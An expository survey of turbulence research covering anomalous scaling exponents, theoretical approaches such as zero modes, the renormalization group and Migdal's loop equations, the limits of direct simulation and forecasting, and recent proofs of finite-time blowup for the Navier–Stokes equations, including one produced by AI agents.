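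A few researchers suspect that the departures from p/3 would vanish at high enough Reynolds numbers. But Iyer and colleagues found that the departure at p = 2 grew at first and then levelled off at ζ₂ = 0.72, with an uncertainty of 0.004. Measurements in the Göttingen wind tunnel gave 0.693 after correction for decay. Neither value is compatible with 2/3. They also differ from each other by far more than their stated errors, so either at least one of the errors is too small or the exponent is not quite the same in both flows.

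### Do the exponents stop growing?

Most surprisingly, the transverse exponents in the 2020 simulations seem to saturate, meaning that they stop growing at high p. At an R_λ of 1,300 they levelled off at about 2. Buaria and Sreenivasan put the value at 2.1 from p = 10 onwards, and found similar behaviour in velocity changes along the paths of drifting particles.

Saturation implies that the flow contains sudden jumps in velocity. If the two points lie on either side of a jump, the velocity difference stays about the same however close together they are, and only the chance of finding a jump between them changes with r. That chance scales as r^ζ_∞, where ζ_∞ is the saturated exponent. Ink in turbulent water behaves the same way because its concentration changes abruptly in places. Iyer and colleagues suggest that transverse velocities jump more than longitudinal ones because pressure opposes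 their steepening less.

The shape of the jumps is less clear. In the multifractal formula, an exponent of 2 corresponds to lines, which are one-dimensional (3 − 1 = 2). Buaria and Sreenivasan therefore suggest thin vortex filaments, while the 2020 paper, which Sreenivasan co-wrote, had suggested vortex sheets. *Comment on the paper 'Saturation and Multifractality of Lagrangian and Eulerian Scaling Exponents'* (2024) accepts the transverse result and explains it by filaments stretching only up to some limit.

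Whether longitudinal exponents saturate is more controversial. A theory by Sreenivasan and Victor Yakhot predicts that they saturate at about 7.3, but only for p above 30, which is far beyond what can be measured. Gupta and Bewley (2026), in *Experimental Evidence for Longitudinal Scaling Exponent Saturation in Shear Turbulence*, reported saturation at 2.2 ± 0.1 from about p = 12. In a wind tunnel at Cornell, they ran two streams of air, one above the other, at speeds that differed by 6 metres per second, and measured the turbulence between them at an R_λ of 1,400. Their probe was 0.06 millimetres long, about half the Kolmogorov length, and took 40,000 readings per second for ten days.

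They also compared the probabilities of large velocity differences at different distances. After they divided each probability by r^2.2, the curves for the largest differences coincided, as saturation requires. At an R_λ of 400 they saw no saturation. However, Iyer and colleagues had applied the same test to longitudinal differences at nearly the same high Reynolds number, and their curves did not coincide. The steady difference in speed between the two streams probably matters, since Gupta and Bewley note that such flows tend to have lower exponents. If so, the exponents for high powers depend on how the turbulence is produced, contrary to Kolmogorov's hope that small eddies would be alike in every flow. The experimenters also had to treat the record from a fixed probe as a snapshot in space, which may bias the results for high powers, though by no more than about 5 per cent according to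 earlier studies.

Even the transverse result alone is a problem for the usual multifractal models, which do not distinguish between the two directions.

### A simpler problem where the derivation works

Physicists have derived exponents of this kind from the governing equation in one related problem. The temperature or dye concentration θ in a moving fluid obeys

∂θ/∂t + (u·∇)θ = κ∇²θ + s

where κ is its diffusivity and s is a source that adds large-scale variations. If θ doesn't affect the flow, it is a passive scalar, and the equation is linear in θ.

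In 1968 Kraichnan simplified the problem by using an artificial velocity u that is random, normally distributed, and independent from one instant to the next. Because θ depends only on earlier velocities, it is independent of the current one. Averages that contain both u and θ therefore reduce exactly to averages of θ alone, which removes the closure problem. On average, the flow acts like an extra diffusion that grows with the distance r between two points as r^ξ, where ξ is a number one can choose.

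For the average square of the difference in θ, the exponent is 2 − ξ, just as dimensional analysis predicts. In 1994 Kraichnan conjectured that the higher exponents would depart from dimensional analysis, and a year later several groups showed that they do. The equation for each higher average has the form "operator acting on the average = known terms". A much simpler equation of the same kind is

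r df/dr − af = r^b

Its solution is f = r^b/(b − a) + Ar^a. The exponent b comes from the right-hand side, much as it would in dimensional analysis. The exponent a comes from the operator on the left, which turns r^a into zero, so r^a is called a zero mode. If a is smaller than b, the zero mode dominates at small r. Conditions at large distances determine the coefficient A, so the law depends on the size of the largest eddies, L, which would be absent from a law derived by dimensional analysis.

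The zero modes in Kraichnan's problem are functions of the positions of several points. Physically, they correspond to combinations of a particle cluster's size and shape that keep the same average as the cluster drifts and spreads in the flow, according to *Simulating passive scalar advection in rough Kraichnan flows* (2026). The scalar in this model is intermittent even though the velocity is not.

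Finding the exponents is still hard. For small ξ in three dimensions, the fourth exponent is about 4ξ/5 less than twice the second. But ξ = 4/3, the choice closest to real turbulence, isn't small. *Fronts in passive scalar turbulence* notes that formulas for the higher exponents exist only in limiting cases. Kraichnan's approximate formula of 1994 matched simulations only near ξ = 1.

This method doesn't carry over to the Navier–Stokes equations because the velocity field in them carries itself along. The closure problem therefore remains, and there is no closed linear equation in which to look for zero modes. Looking for a contradiction between Kolmogorov's p/3 and the infinite chain of averaged equations doesn't help either. Eyink and Frisch recall that physicists have known since 1966 that the two are compatible at infinite Reynolds number. The same is true for the Burgers equation, a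 simplified fluid equation without pressure, even though its solutions form shocks and have quite different exponents.

Some recent progress has come from shell models, which replace the flow with one variable for each eddy size. *Perturbative anomalous exponents from Kolmogorov multipliers* (2026) calculates the exponents of a scalar in such a model when the random part of the velocity is weak. The correction is quadratic in p, as in the lognormal model. *First-principles perturbative theory of anomalous scaling in a stochastic shell model* (2026) does a similar calculation for a randomly varying energy cascade, using a hidden symmetry of the model's equations.

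### The renormalization group

After the renormalization group explained the critical point of fluids, many physicists tried it on turbulence in the 1980s. The method averages over the motion one range of scales at a time and tracks how the effective equations change. If they settle into a fixed form, that form should determine the exponents. These attempts ran into technical difficulties. They also typically assumed stirring at every scale. *Functional renormalisation group approach to shell models of turbulence* (2022) reports that when such stirring dominates, a shell model's exponents follow dimensional analysis. The intermittent exponents appear when the stirring acts only at large scales.

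The functional version of the method tracks whole functions instead of a few constants. In *Fully developed isotropic turbulence* (2014), Canet, Delamotte and Wschebor used it to find a fixed form for turbulence in two and three dimensions. They showed that this form lacks ordinary scale invariance, which allows for intermittency, but did not calculate the exponents. *Functional renormalisation group for turbulence* (2022) describes the main result since then, a formula derived from the Navier–Stokes equations for how velocities at different places and times are related. The formula is exact in the limit of very small eddies, but its leading term vanishes for velocities measured at the same moment, which are the ones used to define ζ_p. An outside review, *Recent Developments in Theories of Inhomogeneous and Anisotropic Turbulence* (2022), says the approach "shows promise", while the 2022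 work on shell models still lists calculating intermittency from the Navier–Stokes equations as unsolved.

### Migdal's loop equations

The physicist Alexander Migdal claims to have an exact solution for turbulence that dies away without stirring, which he first set out in *To the theory of decaying turbulence* (2023). He works with the circulation Γ, the sum of the velocity along a closed loop, instead of the velocity at each point. The average of exp(iΓ/ν) over many flows obeys a linear equation, but in the infinite-dimensional space of all loops. In his solution, called the Euler ensemble, the statistics of the flow come from random walks on star-shaped polygons.

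The theory has no adjustable constants. It predicts that the energy eventually falls as t^(−5/4) and that the spectrum of small eddies falls as k^(−7/2). *Number Theory of Decaying Turbulence 3* (2026) states that the slope of the spectrum changes continuously, with no extended range of Kolmogorov's k^(−5/3). Since the theory covers only decaying turbulence, it would not by itself explain the exponents measured in simulations of steadily stirred flow.

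Brué and De Lellis (2025), in *Some rigorous remarks on Migdal's momentum loop equation*, checked parts of the mathematics. They gave the loop equation a rigorous meaning for flows whose statistics are the same everywhere. The next step changes variables by a kind of Fourier transform, but the result generally can't be an ordinary probability distribution. Replacing the loops with polygons of N sides avoids this problem, and they confirmed that the Euler ensemble solves the resulting equation. But they could not control the errors in the part of Migdal's approximation that represents transport by the flow. In his review of the theory, *Geometric Solution of Turbulence as Diffusion in Loop Space* (2025), Migdal counts their paper as confirmation. Their paper confirms a solution of the polygon equation, but does not prove that real decaying flows approach it.

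Rodhiya and Sreenivasan (2026), in *The asymptotic state of decaying turbulence*, tested Migdal's theory in simulations, some of which ran for more than 200,000 turnover times of the initial large eddies. The starting flows had large-scale energy spectra proportional to either k² or k⁴. From the k² start, the energy fell as t^(−1.25) at the highest Reynolds numbers, as Migdal predicts, while an older theory gives t^(−1.2). The measured exponent fell from 1.31 to 1.25 as the Reynolds number rose, so only runs at higher Reynolds numbers could exclude 1.2. From the k⁴ start, the energy fell as t^(−10/7), about t^(−1.43), which agrees with the older theory's prediction for that case rather than Migdal's.

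In both cases the average squared velocity difference varied with distance much as Migdal predicts. The k^(−7/2) spectrum did not appear, but viscosity may have hidden it, since the initial R_λ was at most 145. The k^(−5/3) range that Rodhiya and Sreenivasan put into the starting flow soon disappeared.

Migdal replies in his review that the theory describes turbulence in infinite space, while the edges of the box affect the largest eddies in a simulation. He recommends comparing enstrophy, the total squared rotation of the fluid, which depends mostly on small eddies. This only partly resolves the disagreement, because enstrophy from the k⁴ start fell as t^(−2.42), while the theory predicts t^(−2.25).

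## If computers can solve the equations, what is left to explain?

A computer can solve the Navier–Stokes equations for a turbulent flow without a closure or any fitted constants, as long as its grid is fine enough to capture the smallest eddies. This method, direct numerical simulation (DNS), gives averages that mostly agree well with measurements. Simulating the air around a lorry this way still takes far too much computation, and DNS can't forecast any particular turbulent flow far ahead. People also disagree about whether a simulation that gets the averages right explains them.

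### The cost of a full simulation

The largest eddies are about Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest. A grid that contains the largest and resolves the smallest therefore needs about Re^(3/4) points in each direction, so

number of grid points ≈ (Re^(3/4))³ = Re^(9/4)

The computer advances the flow in small steps of time. The calculation goes wrong if fluid crosses much more than one grid cell per step, so following the flow while the largest eddies turn over once takes about another Re^(3/4) steps. This gives

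total work ≈ Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³

and doubling the Reynolds number makes the simulation eight times as expensive.

Water moving at 0.5 metres per second in a 2-centimetre pipe has a Reynolds number of 10⁴, and simulating it requires about 10⁹ points. Air flowing along a 6-metre van at 90 kilometres per hour has a Reynolds number of about 10⁷. Simulating that requires about 6 × 10¹⁵ points and a billion times as much computation.

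These formulas show how the amount of computation grows, but they underestimate the total. The Frontier simulation's Taylor-scale Reynolds number R_λ of 2,500 corresponds to an ordinary Reynolds number of roughly 190,000. The formula gives 0.7 trillion points for this, but Yeung's team used 35 trillion, mainly because the simulated box has to be several times wider than the largest eddies. The fastest fluid in the box limits the time step, so one turnover of the large eddies takes about 300,000 steps. At 13 seconds per step on a little under half of the machine, that takes 45 days. By the Re³ rule, one turnover for the van would take nearly 20,000 years, even if the machine had enough memory.

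Intermittency further increases the computation needed, because the most intense motions are smaller than the Kolmogorov length. Yakhot and Sreenivasan estimated in 2005 that resolving all of them would make the computation grow with the Reynolds number as Re⁴ instead of Re³.

### From 32 points a side to 32,768

Steven Orszag and G. S. Patterson ran the first direct simulation of three-dimensional turbulence in 1972. Their grid had 32 points along each side, or 32,768 in all, while the Frontier grid has 32,768 points along each side.

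*Investigation of the transfer and dissipation of energy in isotropic turbulence* (2013) gives the record at the time as 2,048 points a side, at an R_λ of 732, on Japan's Earth Simulator. Yeung (2021), in *Extreme Events and Extreme Computing*, described a code that could handle 18,432 points a side. The Frontier run still held the record in February 2026, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

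Other fluid simulations have used more grid points. insideHPC's *Oak Ridge Reports Largest CFD Simulation Achieved on Frontier* (2025) describes a simulation of rocket exhaust with over 100 trillion, but calls incompressible turbulence a "quite different challenge". The exhaust travels at 14 times the speed of sound, and the number of grid points doesn't show whether a simulation captures the smallest eddies.

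Computing power has grown about a millionfold every 25 years since the 1970s. If this growth continued, in a little over twenty years simulating the van would take 45 days per turnover. Brute-force simulation is slow but not hopeless for a van, though aircraft and weather systems are much further off.

### What simulations have added to experiments

A hot wire in a wind tunnel usually records one or two components of velocity at one point. In a simulation, researchers can read all three components and the pressure at every grid point, much as they can read every weight in a neural network. One snapshot from the Frontier run fills half a petabyte. Johns Hopkins University has put it online, so anyone can place virtual probes in the flow.

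Complete data of this kind let researchers compare dissipation with enstrophy (squared rotation). Both are very hard to measure fully in a laboratory, because this requires the rate of change of every velocity component in every direction at a point. Earlier data suggested that extreme values are more common for enstrophy than for dissipation, but Nelkin argued in 1999 that the extremes of both must grow in the same way as the Reynolds number rises. Yeung's team found support for both ideas between an R_λ of 390 and 2,500. Extreme enstrophy was more common, but the ratio between the averages of its higher powers and those of dissipation hardly changed over this range.

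Researchers can also run experiments in simulation that no laboratory could. In 1991 Javier Jiménez and Parviz Moin shrank a simulated channel until it was barely large enough for turbulence to persist. A single cycle remained near the wall, in which vortices create streaks and the streaks break up into new vortices. This showed that turbulence near a wall can sustain itself without large eddies from further out.

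The velocity gradient statistics from the Frontier run agree well with earlier measurements. Some disagreements remain, such as the one over ζ₂, but sometimes the measurements are in doubt rather than the simulation. *High Reynolds number trends of centerline mean velocity and normal stress* (2025) reports that measurements along the centre line of a pipe, among the simplest possible, are "far from agreeing" between facilities.

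Simulations also have faults. A grid that is too coarse exaggerates the extremes. In the Frontier run, fluid that leaves one face of the box re-enters at the opposite face, and an artificial force stirs the largest eddies. These choices make the calculation faster and probably have little effect on small eddies, but they make the run unreliable for studying large ones.

### Why exact equations do not give long forecasts

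A short sum shows why better measurements hardly extend a forecast, as Lorenz argued in 1969. In Kolmogorov's theory, an eddy of size ℓ turns over in a time of about ε^(−1/3)ℓ^(2/3), so an eddy half as wide needs only 0.63 times as long. Suppose an error takes one turnover time to spoil eddies of each size before it reaches those twice as wide. Starting from an infinitely small eddy, it reaches the largest in

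T = τ_L(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7τ_L

where τ_L is the turnover time of the largest eddies. In the stirred tank with 8-centimetre eddies, τ_L is 0.4 seconds and the limit is about 1.1 seconds. Someone who measured every eddy down to 1 centimetre could forecast for 0.8 seconds. Measuring down to 1 millimetre would add 0.2 seconds, and measuring down to a tenth of a millimetre would add only another 0.05.

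Lorenz estimated that cumulus clouds can be predicted at most about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days and the largest patterns a few weeks. The sum of the turnover times is finite only because smaller eddies turn over faster. Winds at scales of many hundreds of kilometres have a spectrum closer to k^(−3), where eddies of every size have about the same turnover time, so the limit for weather depends a lot on the behaviour of smaller scales.

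Viscosity also weakens the argument. There are no faster eddies below the Kolmogorov length, so very small errors grow only exponentially, as in ordinary chaos. Lorenz's limit is therefore not absolute for the equations themselves at a finite Reynolds number. In a real fluid, however, the error cannot be made arbitrarily small, because the thermal motion of molecules constantly disturbs the smallest eddies.

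Physicists call the extreme form of this behaviour spontaneous stochasticity. Consider two specks of dust a distance r apart. In ordinary chaos they separate at a rate proportional to r, so specks that start at the same point stay together. With Kolmogorov's scaling they separate at a rate of about (εr)^(1/3), which gives

r^(2/3) = r₀^(2/3) + (2/3)ε^(1/3)t

where r₀ is the starting distance. Even with r₀ = 0, this formula puts the specks 5 millimetres apart after a tenth of a second in the tank, if the scaling holds down to zero distance. The equation also allows them to stay together forever, so it no longer determines what happens. The slightest noise decides, and the range of possible outcomes doesn't shrink to one as the noise becomes weaker.

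In 1998 Denis Bernard, Krzysztof Gawędzki and Antti Kupiainen showed that particles behave this way in Kraichnan's artificial random flow. No one has proved the same for the velocity of a Navier–Stokes fluid. If it is true there too, no one can forecast more than the probabilities at very high Reynolds numbers. Yeung already compares the aim of his simulations to giving the chance of rain next week instead of the amount.

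### Machine-learned prediction and control

Neural networks run into a similar limit. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence Physics Governs a Scaling Law for the Machine-Learning Predictability Ceiling*, trained a network to predict the drag on a cylinder from three pressure sensors on its surface. They simulated the flow at Reynolds numbers from 2,000 to 4,000 and scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for always guessing the average. The score fell with the forecast time t as

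R² = exp(−t/τ)

where τ depends on the Reynolds number. At a Reynolds number of 4,000, R² was 0.89 when the network predicted as far ahead as the flow takes to travel one diameter. At that rate it would be about 0.3 after ten diameters.

To explain this, they simulated the flow twice from almost identical starts and tracked the difference. This error grew exponentially until the smallest eddies in the two simulations no longer matched. Its energy then grew in proportion to time, as Kolmogorov's theory predicts. After a time t, the simulations differ in all eddies that turn over in less than about t. The largest of these have a size ℓ of about ε^(1/2)t^(3/2) and an energy of about (εℓ)^(2/3), so the error's energy is about εt. This steady growth makes R² fall in a straight line at first, as it also does in the exponential formula. When they started with a larger error, like that of a neural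 network, there was no exponential stage.

Guan and colleagues tested one very small network, with 74 units in its hidden layers, and three pressure readings leave out most of the flow's current state. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this missing information, so their evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that no better architecture could avoid the limit. In their simulations at a Reynolds number of 4,000, the exponential stage lasted for almost five diameters of travel, which a forecaster with much better data could use. Error growth does explain why any forecast that starts with a sizeable error gets worse in roughly this way.

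Other researchers use networks to identify which parts of a flow matter. Alcántara-Ávila, Cremades and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning reveals the physical mechanisms behind the turbulent kinetic energy*, trained networks to predict how turbulence in a simulated channel gains, moves and loses energy. They then used SHAP, a method from game theory, to score how much each point of the flow contributed to the prediction. Very close to the wall, about 99 per cent of the regions that mattered for predicting energy production lay inside those that mattered for dissipation. Vortices, which people have studied for decades, overlapped poorly with the important regions. The channel's friction Reynolds number was only 125, so these results may not hold for more vigorous turbulence.

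Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues (2025), in *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning*, used such scores to reduce drag. They trained controllers to blow and suck fluid through the wall of a simulated channel. A controller rewarded for lowering the drag itself cut it by 31.9 per cent, one rewarded for weakening the streaks cut it by 20.9 per cent, and one rewarded for weakening the regions with high scores cut it by 33.7 per cent. After subtracting the energy used for control, the controller that targeted high-scoring regions saved 30.6 per cent, and the one that targeted drag directly saved 25.9 per cent.

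*One important step to solve turbulence* describes control of turbulent flows as the ultimate goal and a trillion-dollar problem, compared with the million-dollar prize for mathematicians. But Beneitez and colleagues acknowledge that the scores "do not inherently explain causal relations". An engineer can use the scores to find where to push on a flow without learning why that works.

### Does a simulation explain?

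Richard Feynman took up this question in the chapter on viscous flow in his *Lectures on Physics* (volume II, chapter 41). Turbulence between rotating cylinders can form a spiral like a barber's pole, and he said that nobody could see this pattern in the equations. He hoped that people would one day find "a method of understanding the qualitative content of equations". Simulations have since reproduced the spiral. But earlier in the same volume, Feynman, crediting Paul Dirac, wrote that one understands an equation if one can tell what its solutions are like without actually solving it. Simulating the spiral doesn't meet this test by itself, because a simulation works by solving the equations.

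One can object that the test is too strict. The equations determine the averages, simulations compute them correctly without any further law, and the only remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required. Chemists don't call a molecule's shape unexplained just because they need a computer to derive it from quantum mechanics. On this view, turbulence is solved in principle and will gradually stop seeming mysterious, as ordinary liquids did.

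Nelkin, who drew that comparison with liquids, wrote in *Resource Letter TF-1* that simulation is "not a substitute for a physical understanding" of the statistics. He had already asked, in the title of a 1992 article, in what sense turbulence is an unsolved problem. Sreenivasan and Jörg Schumacher were still asking, in the title of a 2025 review, when we may regard it as solved.

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that even if we can reduce everything to simple laws, we may not be able to reconstruct the world from them. Direct simulation is a partial counterexample, because the computer does reconstruct the flow from the laws. But Anderson also thought that large systems need concepts of their own, and that claim holds up well. Each snapshot from the Frontier run contains half a petabyte of velocities and pressures. Yeung's team could make sense of this data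 only because Kolmogorov and others had already thought of the spectrum, the inertial range and the Kolmogorov length, none of which appears in the equations.

The philosopher Robert Batterman distinguishes between explaining why something happened in one case and explaining why the same pattern appears in cases that differ in their details. A simulation of a jet provides the first kind of explanation quite well. Simulating a jet, a wake and a tidal channel would give three spectra with nearly the same slope, but wouldn't show why the slopes agree. Physicists used the renormalization group to explain this kind of agreement between different fluids at the critical point. Turbulence has no equivalent derivation, only Kolmogorov's assumption that most details don't matter.

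Another philosopher, Margaret Morrison, argued that a simulation can have the same standing as an experimental measurement. If she is right, an exponent from a simulation is another measured fact that needs explaining. Researchers use the exponents ζ_p this way, comparing them with theories whether the values come from a computer or a wind tunnel. Her view fits less well with the work of Jiménez and Moin, who shrank a simulated channel and found out what turbulence near a wall needs to sustain itself. Most people would call that an explanation of a mechanism. Nobody has explained the exponents ζ_p in a comparable way, although zero modes explain the corresponding exponents for Kraichnan's passive scalar.

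A theory would also make extrapolation safer. The dimensionless dissipation rate D levels off in the Frontier simulations, but without the runs at an R_λ of about 1,600 and 2,500, Yeung's team would have reached a different conclusion. Using the same method to check whether D stays level up to an R_λ of 25,000 would take about a million times as much computing.

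## Can solutions of the equations break down?

Smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without bound in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents proved this for a fluid pushed by a smooth force, and in November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved it for a fluid with no external force. No simulation could have settled the question, because such a flow eventually develops details too fine for any grid to capture. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for about ninety years, and much of what they learned was why the obvious methods fail.

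### The four statements of the prize problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution. Fefferman's official description listed four statements, and a proof of any one of them would count as a solution. In all four, the viscosity is positive and the initial velocity is smooth.

| | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth start has a solution that stays smooth forever |
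| B | Periodic box | None | The same as A |
| C | Infinite | Any smooth force allowed | For some start and some force, no solution stays smooth forever |
| D | Periodic box | Any smooth force allowed | The same as C |

A periodic box has its opposite faces joined, as in the Frontier simulation. In infinite space, the starting velocity and the force must fall off quickly with distance, and the energy must stay bounded.

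Proving C would also disprove A only if the flow breaks down with no force acting on it. A flow that breaks down under a force would still prove C, but it would leave A open.

C and D allow a force, but it must stay smooth through the moment of breakdown and afterwards, so the fluid has to produce the infinite speed by its own motion. Without this requirement, an infinite force could produce the infinite speed. One could pick any incompressible flow that blows up, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force, but that force normally becomes infinite too, which C and D rule out.

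### Solutions in a weaker sense

The best general tool is the energy of the flow. Multiplying the momentum equation by the velocity and adding up over all of space removes the transport and pressure terms, which only move energy around. With the density set to 1, this leaves

d/dt ∫½|u|² dx = −ν∫|∇u|² dx + ∫f·u dx

Without an external force, the fluid's energy can only fall. In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray used this to construct solutions that last forever. He slightly smoothed the carrying velocity in the transport term, which prevents breakdown, and then reduced the smoothing to zero. The energy bound held at every level of smoothing, which was enough to guarantee that some limit exists.

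The limit may be too rough to have a rate of change at every point, so Leray used a weaker definition of a solution. One multiplies the equations by a smooth test function, integrates over space and time, and uses integration by parts to move the rates of change from the velocity onto the test function. A velocity that satisfies the resulting equation for every test function is a weak solution. Every smooth solution is a weak solution, but a velocity with spikes can be one too. Leray could not show that a weak solution that starts smooth stays smooth, or that each starting velocity has only one weak solution.

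In 1982 Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg proved a limit on how large the set of breakdown points can be. For a slightly restricted class of weak solutions, all the points in space and time where a solution breaks down can be covered with small cylinders, each of radius r and duration r², whose radii add up to as little as one likes. Covering a line one metre long at a single moment takes at least 1/(2r) cylinders, whose radii add up to at least half a metre. These solutions therefore can't break down along even a short line, but the theorem doesn't rule out breakdown at isolated points.

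### Why energy is not enough

If u(x, t) solves the equations without a force, so does

u_λ(x, t) = λu(λx, λ²t)

for any positive λ, with the same viscosity. Every term in the momentum equation gains the same factor, λ³. The new flow is a copy of the old one, λ times smaller and λ times faster, and everything in it happens in a fraction 1/λ² of the time. Its energy is

∫|λu(λx)|² dx = λ² × λ⁻³ × ∫|u|² dx = (1/λ)∫|u|² dx

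A copy a thousand times smaller therefore moves a thousand times faster but has a thousandth of the energy, so a bound on the total energy limits the speed less and less at smaller scales.

If a flow turned itself into a copy half as wide, then a quarter as wide, and so on, each copy would move twice as fast as the last and need only half its energy. Friction could dissipate the other half at every step. If the first step took one second, the whole series would take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and the speed would then be infinite. This would not violate the energy law. In two dimensions, scaling the width by λ multiplies the energy by λ² × λ⁻² = 1, so a small copy needs as much energy as a large one, which is one reason smooth solutions last forever there.

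A quantity that rescaling leaves unchanged, such as ∫|u|³ dx, would be more useful. Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák proved in 2003 that an unforced solution stays smooth as long as this integral stays bounded, but nobody has shown that it always does.

In 2014 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed that this difficulty blocks whole classes of proof. He replaced the transport term with an average of altered copies, made by rotating and rescaling the velocity fields and changing the weights of their component waves. The new term conserves energy and satisfies the standard upper bounds on the size of the original term. Tao then built a smooth solution of the new equation that blows up. Its energy stays at one scale until a delayed trigger passes most of it quickly to the next smaller scale, where the same thing happens faster. The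 delay is essential because energy that leaked away gradually would spread over many scales, and viscosity would have time to remove it.

Any argument for smoothness that uses only the energy law and those upper bounds must fail, because it would also apply to Tao's equation, which has solutions that break down. A successful argument would need some finer property of the real transport term that averaging destroys. The result did not show that solutions of the real equations break down, but Tao suggested that one might arrange water to do something similar, as a sort of machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself.

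### The road through the Euler equations

Most people looked for breakdown first in the Euler equations, which have no viscosity to smooth the flow. Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes".

The quantity to watch is the vorticity, ω = ∇×u, which measures local rotation. In the Euler equations without a force it obeys

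∂ω/∂t + (u·∇)ω = (ω·∇)u

The right-hand side represents stretching. When the flow stretches a vortex along its axis, the vortex gets thinner and spins faster. If the rate of stretching were proportional to the vorticity, the equation would be roughly dω/dt = ω², whose solution 1/(T − t) becomes infinite at time T. In a real flow the stretching may weaken before that happens. Thomas Beale, Tosio Kato and Andrew Majda proved in 1984 that a smooth solution can break down only if the maximum vorticity, added up over time, becomes infinite, so this is the quantity to check in simulations.

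In *Toward the Finite-Time Blowup of the 3D Axisymmetric Euler Equations*, Luo and Hou (2014) simulated fluid in a cylinder, with the top and bottom halves of the fluid spinning in opposite directions. Where the halves meet at the wall, the maximum vorticity grew about 300-million-fold. Córdoba regards this as the first really serious claim of a singularity, but the simulation stopped at a finite value, so it can't prove that the growth continues.

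Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved the blow-up in 2022. They used coordinates that zoom in on the wall as fast as the blow-up pattern shrinks, so the pattern looks fixed. They computed an approximation of this pattern, then proved that a true solution starting near it stays near it forever in the zoomed coordinates, which means the solution becomes infinite in the original ones. To keep rounding errors from invalidating the proof, they used a computer to calculate strict upper and lower bounds for each number they needed.

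The wall was a drawback because the prize problem doesn't have one. As Fefferman told Quanta Magazine, "without a boundary it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". Elgindi removed the wall in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for C^{1,α} Solutions to the Incompressible Euler Equations* (2019), but the fluid had to start with a velocity that wasn't fully smooth. The velocity's first rates of change were continuous, but in places they changed too sharply to have rates of change of their own.

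Many mathematicians suspected that a singularity without a wall would be unstable, so that the slightest error would turn the flow away from it. An ordinary simulation would then never find it, however fine the grid. In September 2025, Buckmaster and others from Google DeepMind and several universities avoided this problem by training neural networks to satisfy the zoomed equations directly instead of following a flow forward in time. They found very accurate numerical candidates for new families of unstable singularities in simpler fluid equations, but these still needed proofs. A year later another team used a neural network to find an apparently stable candidate for the Euler equations in open space. Tao (2026) noted that a rigorous proof of its stability was still missing and might take enormous effort.

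### Building a singularity in layers

The approach behind the results of early September was quite different, and originally used no computers. Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed it in a 2021 doctoral dissertation under Córdoba, and the two then extended it together. They start with a smooth flow and keep adding small waves, each much finer than the one before. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, gives the idea in abstract form. Write the equation of motion as N(u) = f. Given a solution with N(u_lo) = f_lo, look for a finer wave u_hi such that

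N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi

where u_hi becomes large near the time of breakdown while f_hi stays tiny. Then treat the sum as the new starting flow and repeat without end.

A tiny force can produce a large wave because it only has to create a small disturbance, which the existing flow then stretches and makes grow exponentially. In a shorter post, Tao (2026) adds that the fine waves hardly affect the coarse flow in return. Each layer takes over just in time to amplify the next.

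The hard part is keeping the total force smooth. If the force for a layer has strength a and wavenumber N, its k-th derivative has size about aN^k. Suppose N doubles from each layer to the next. With a = N⁻³, the force and its first two derivatives have finite totals, but the third derivative does not. With a = e^(−N), every derivative has a finite total. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved breakdown for the Euler equations with a force of the rougher kind. They later proved it with a smooth force for a simpler equation, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand.

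Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, and Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, took up this programme with a lot of help from language models. On 7 September 2026 they released proofs of breakdown with a smooth force for the porous-medium equation, an equation of buoyant flow and the three-dimensional Euler equations. Tao wrote that day that the Navier–Stokes case looked feasible in the near future. OpenAI announced a result for that case about twelve hours after their release.

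### OpenAI's vortex

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves statement C. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that drives a fluid from rest to infinite speed at time 1, while the total energy stays bounded. The force acts only within a limited region and for a limited time. The motion also stays within a limited region, so the same flow fits into a periodic box, which proves statement D.

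The flow is a vortex whose core shrinks onto a single point. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and leaves along it, upwards and downwards. Moving inwards speeds up the rotation, as when a spinning skater pulls in their arms. Viscosity carries some of the spin back out, but the inflow replaces it fast enough for the speed to keep growing. If τ is the time left before breakdown, then

core radius ∝ τ^(1/2)

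core height ∝ τ^(1/2−h)

greatest speed ∝ τ^(−1/2−h)

where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The volume is proportional to the radius squared times the height, and the energy to the volume times the speed squared, so

core energy ∝ τ^(3/2−h) × τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h)

which falls to zero. For example, take h = 0.005 and let the remaining time shrink by a factor of a million. The core becomes 1,000 times narrower and about 1,070 times faster, and its energy falls by a factor of about 800. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) compares the lengthening core to spaghetti, but the lengthening is very gradual. In this example the ratio of height to radius grows by only 7 per cent.

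If h were 0, the core would exactly follow the rescaling described on the previous pages, with λ = τ^(−1/2). Leray suggested looking for an unforced solution that keeps its shape in this way, but in 1996 Jindřich Nečas, Michael Růžička and Šverák proved that none exists with a reasonable shape. OpenAI's vortex is forced and departs slightly from that scaling, so the 1996 theorem doesn't apply to it. The departure is small enough that viscosity never becomes negligible. The rotation's Reynolds number, based on the core's radius, grows without limit, but the inflow's stays bounded.

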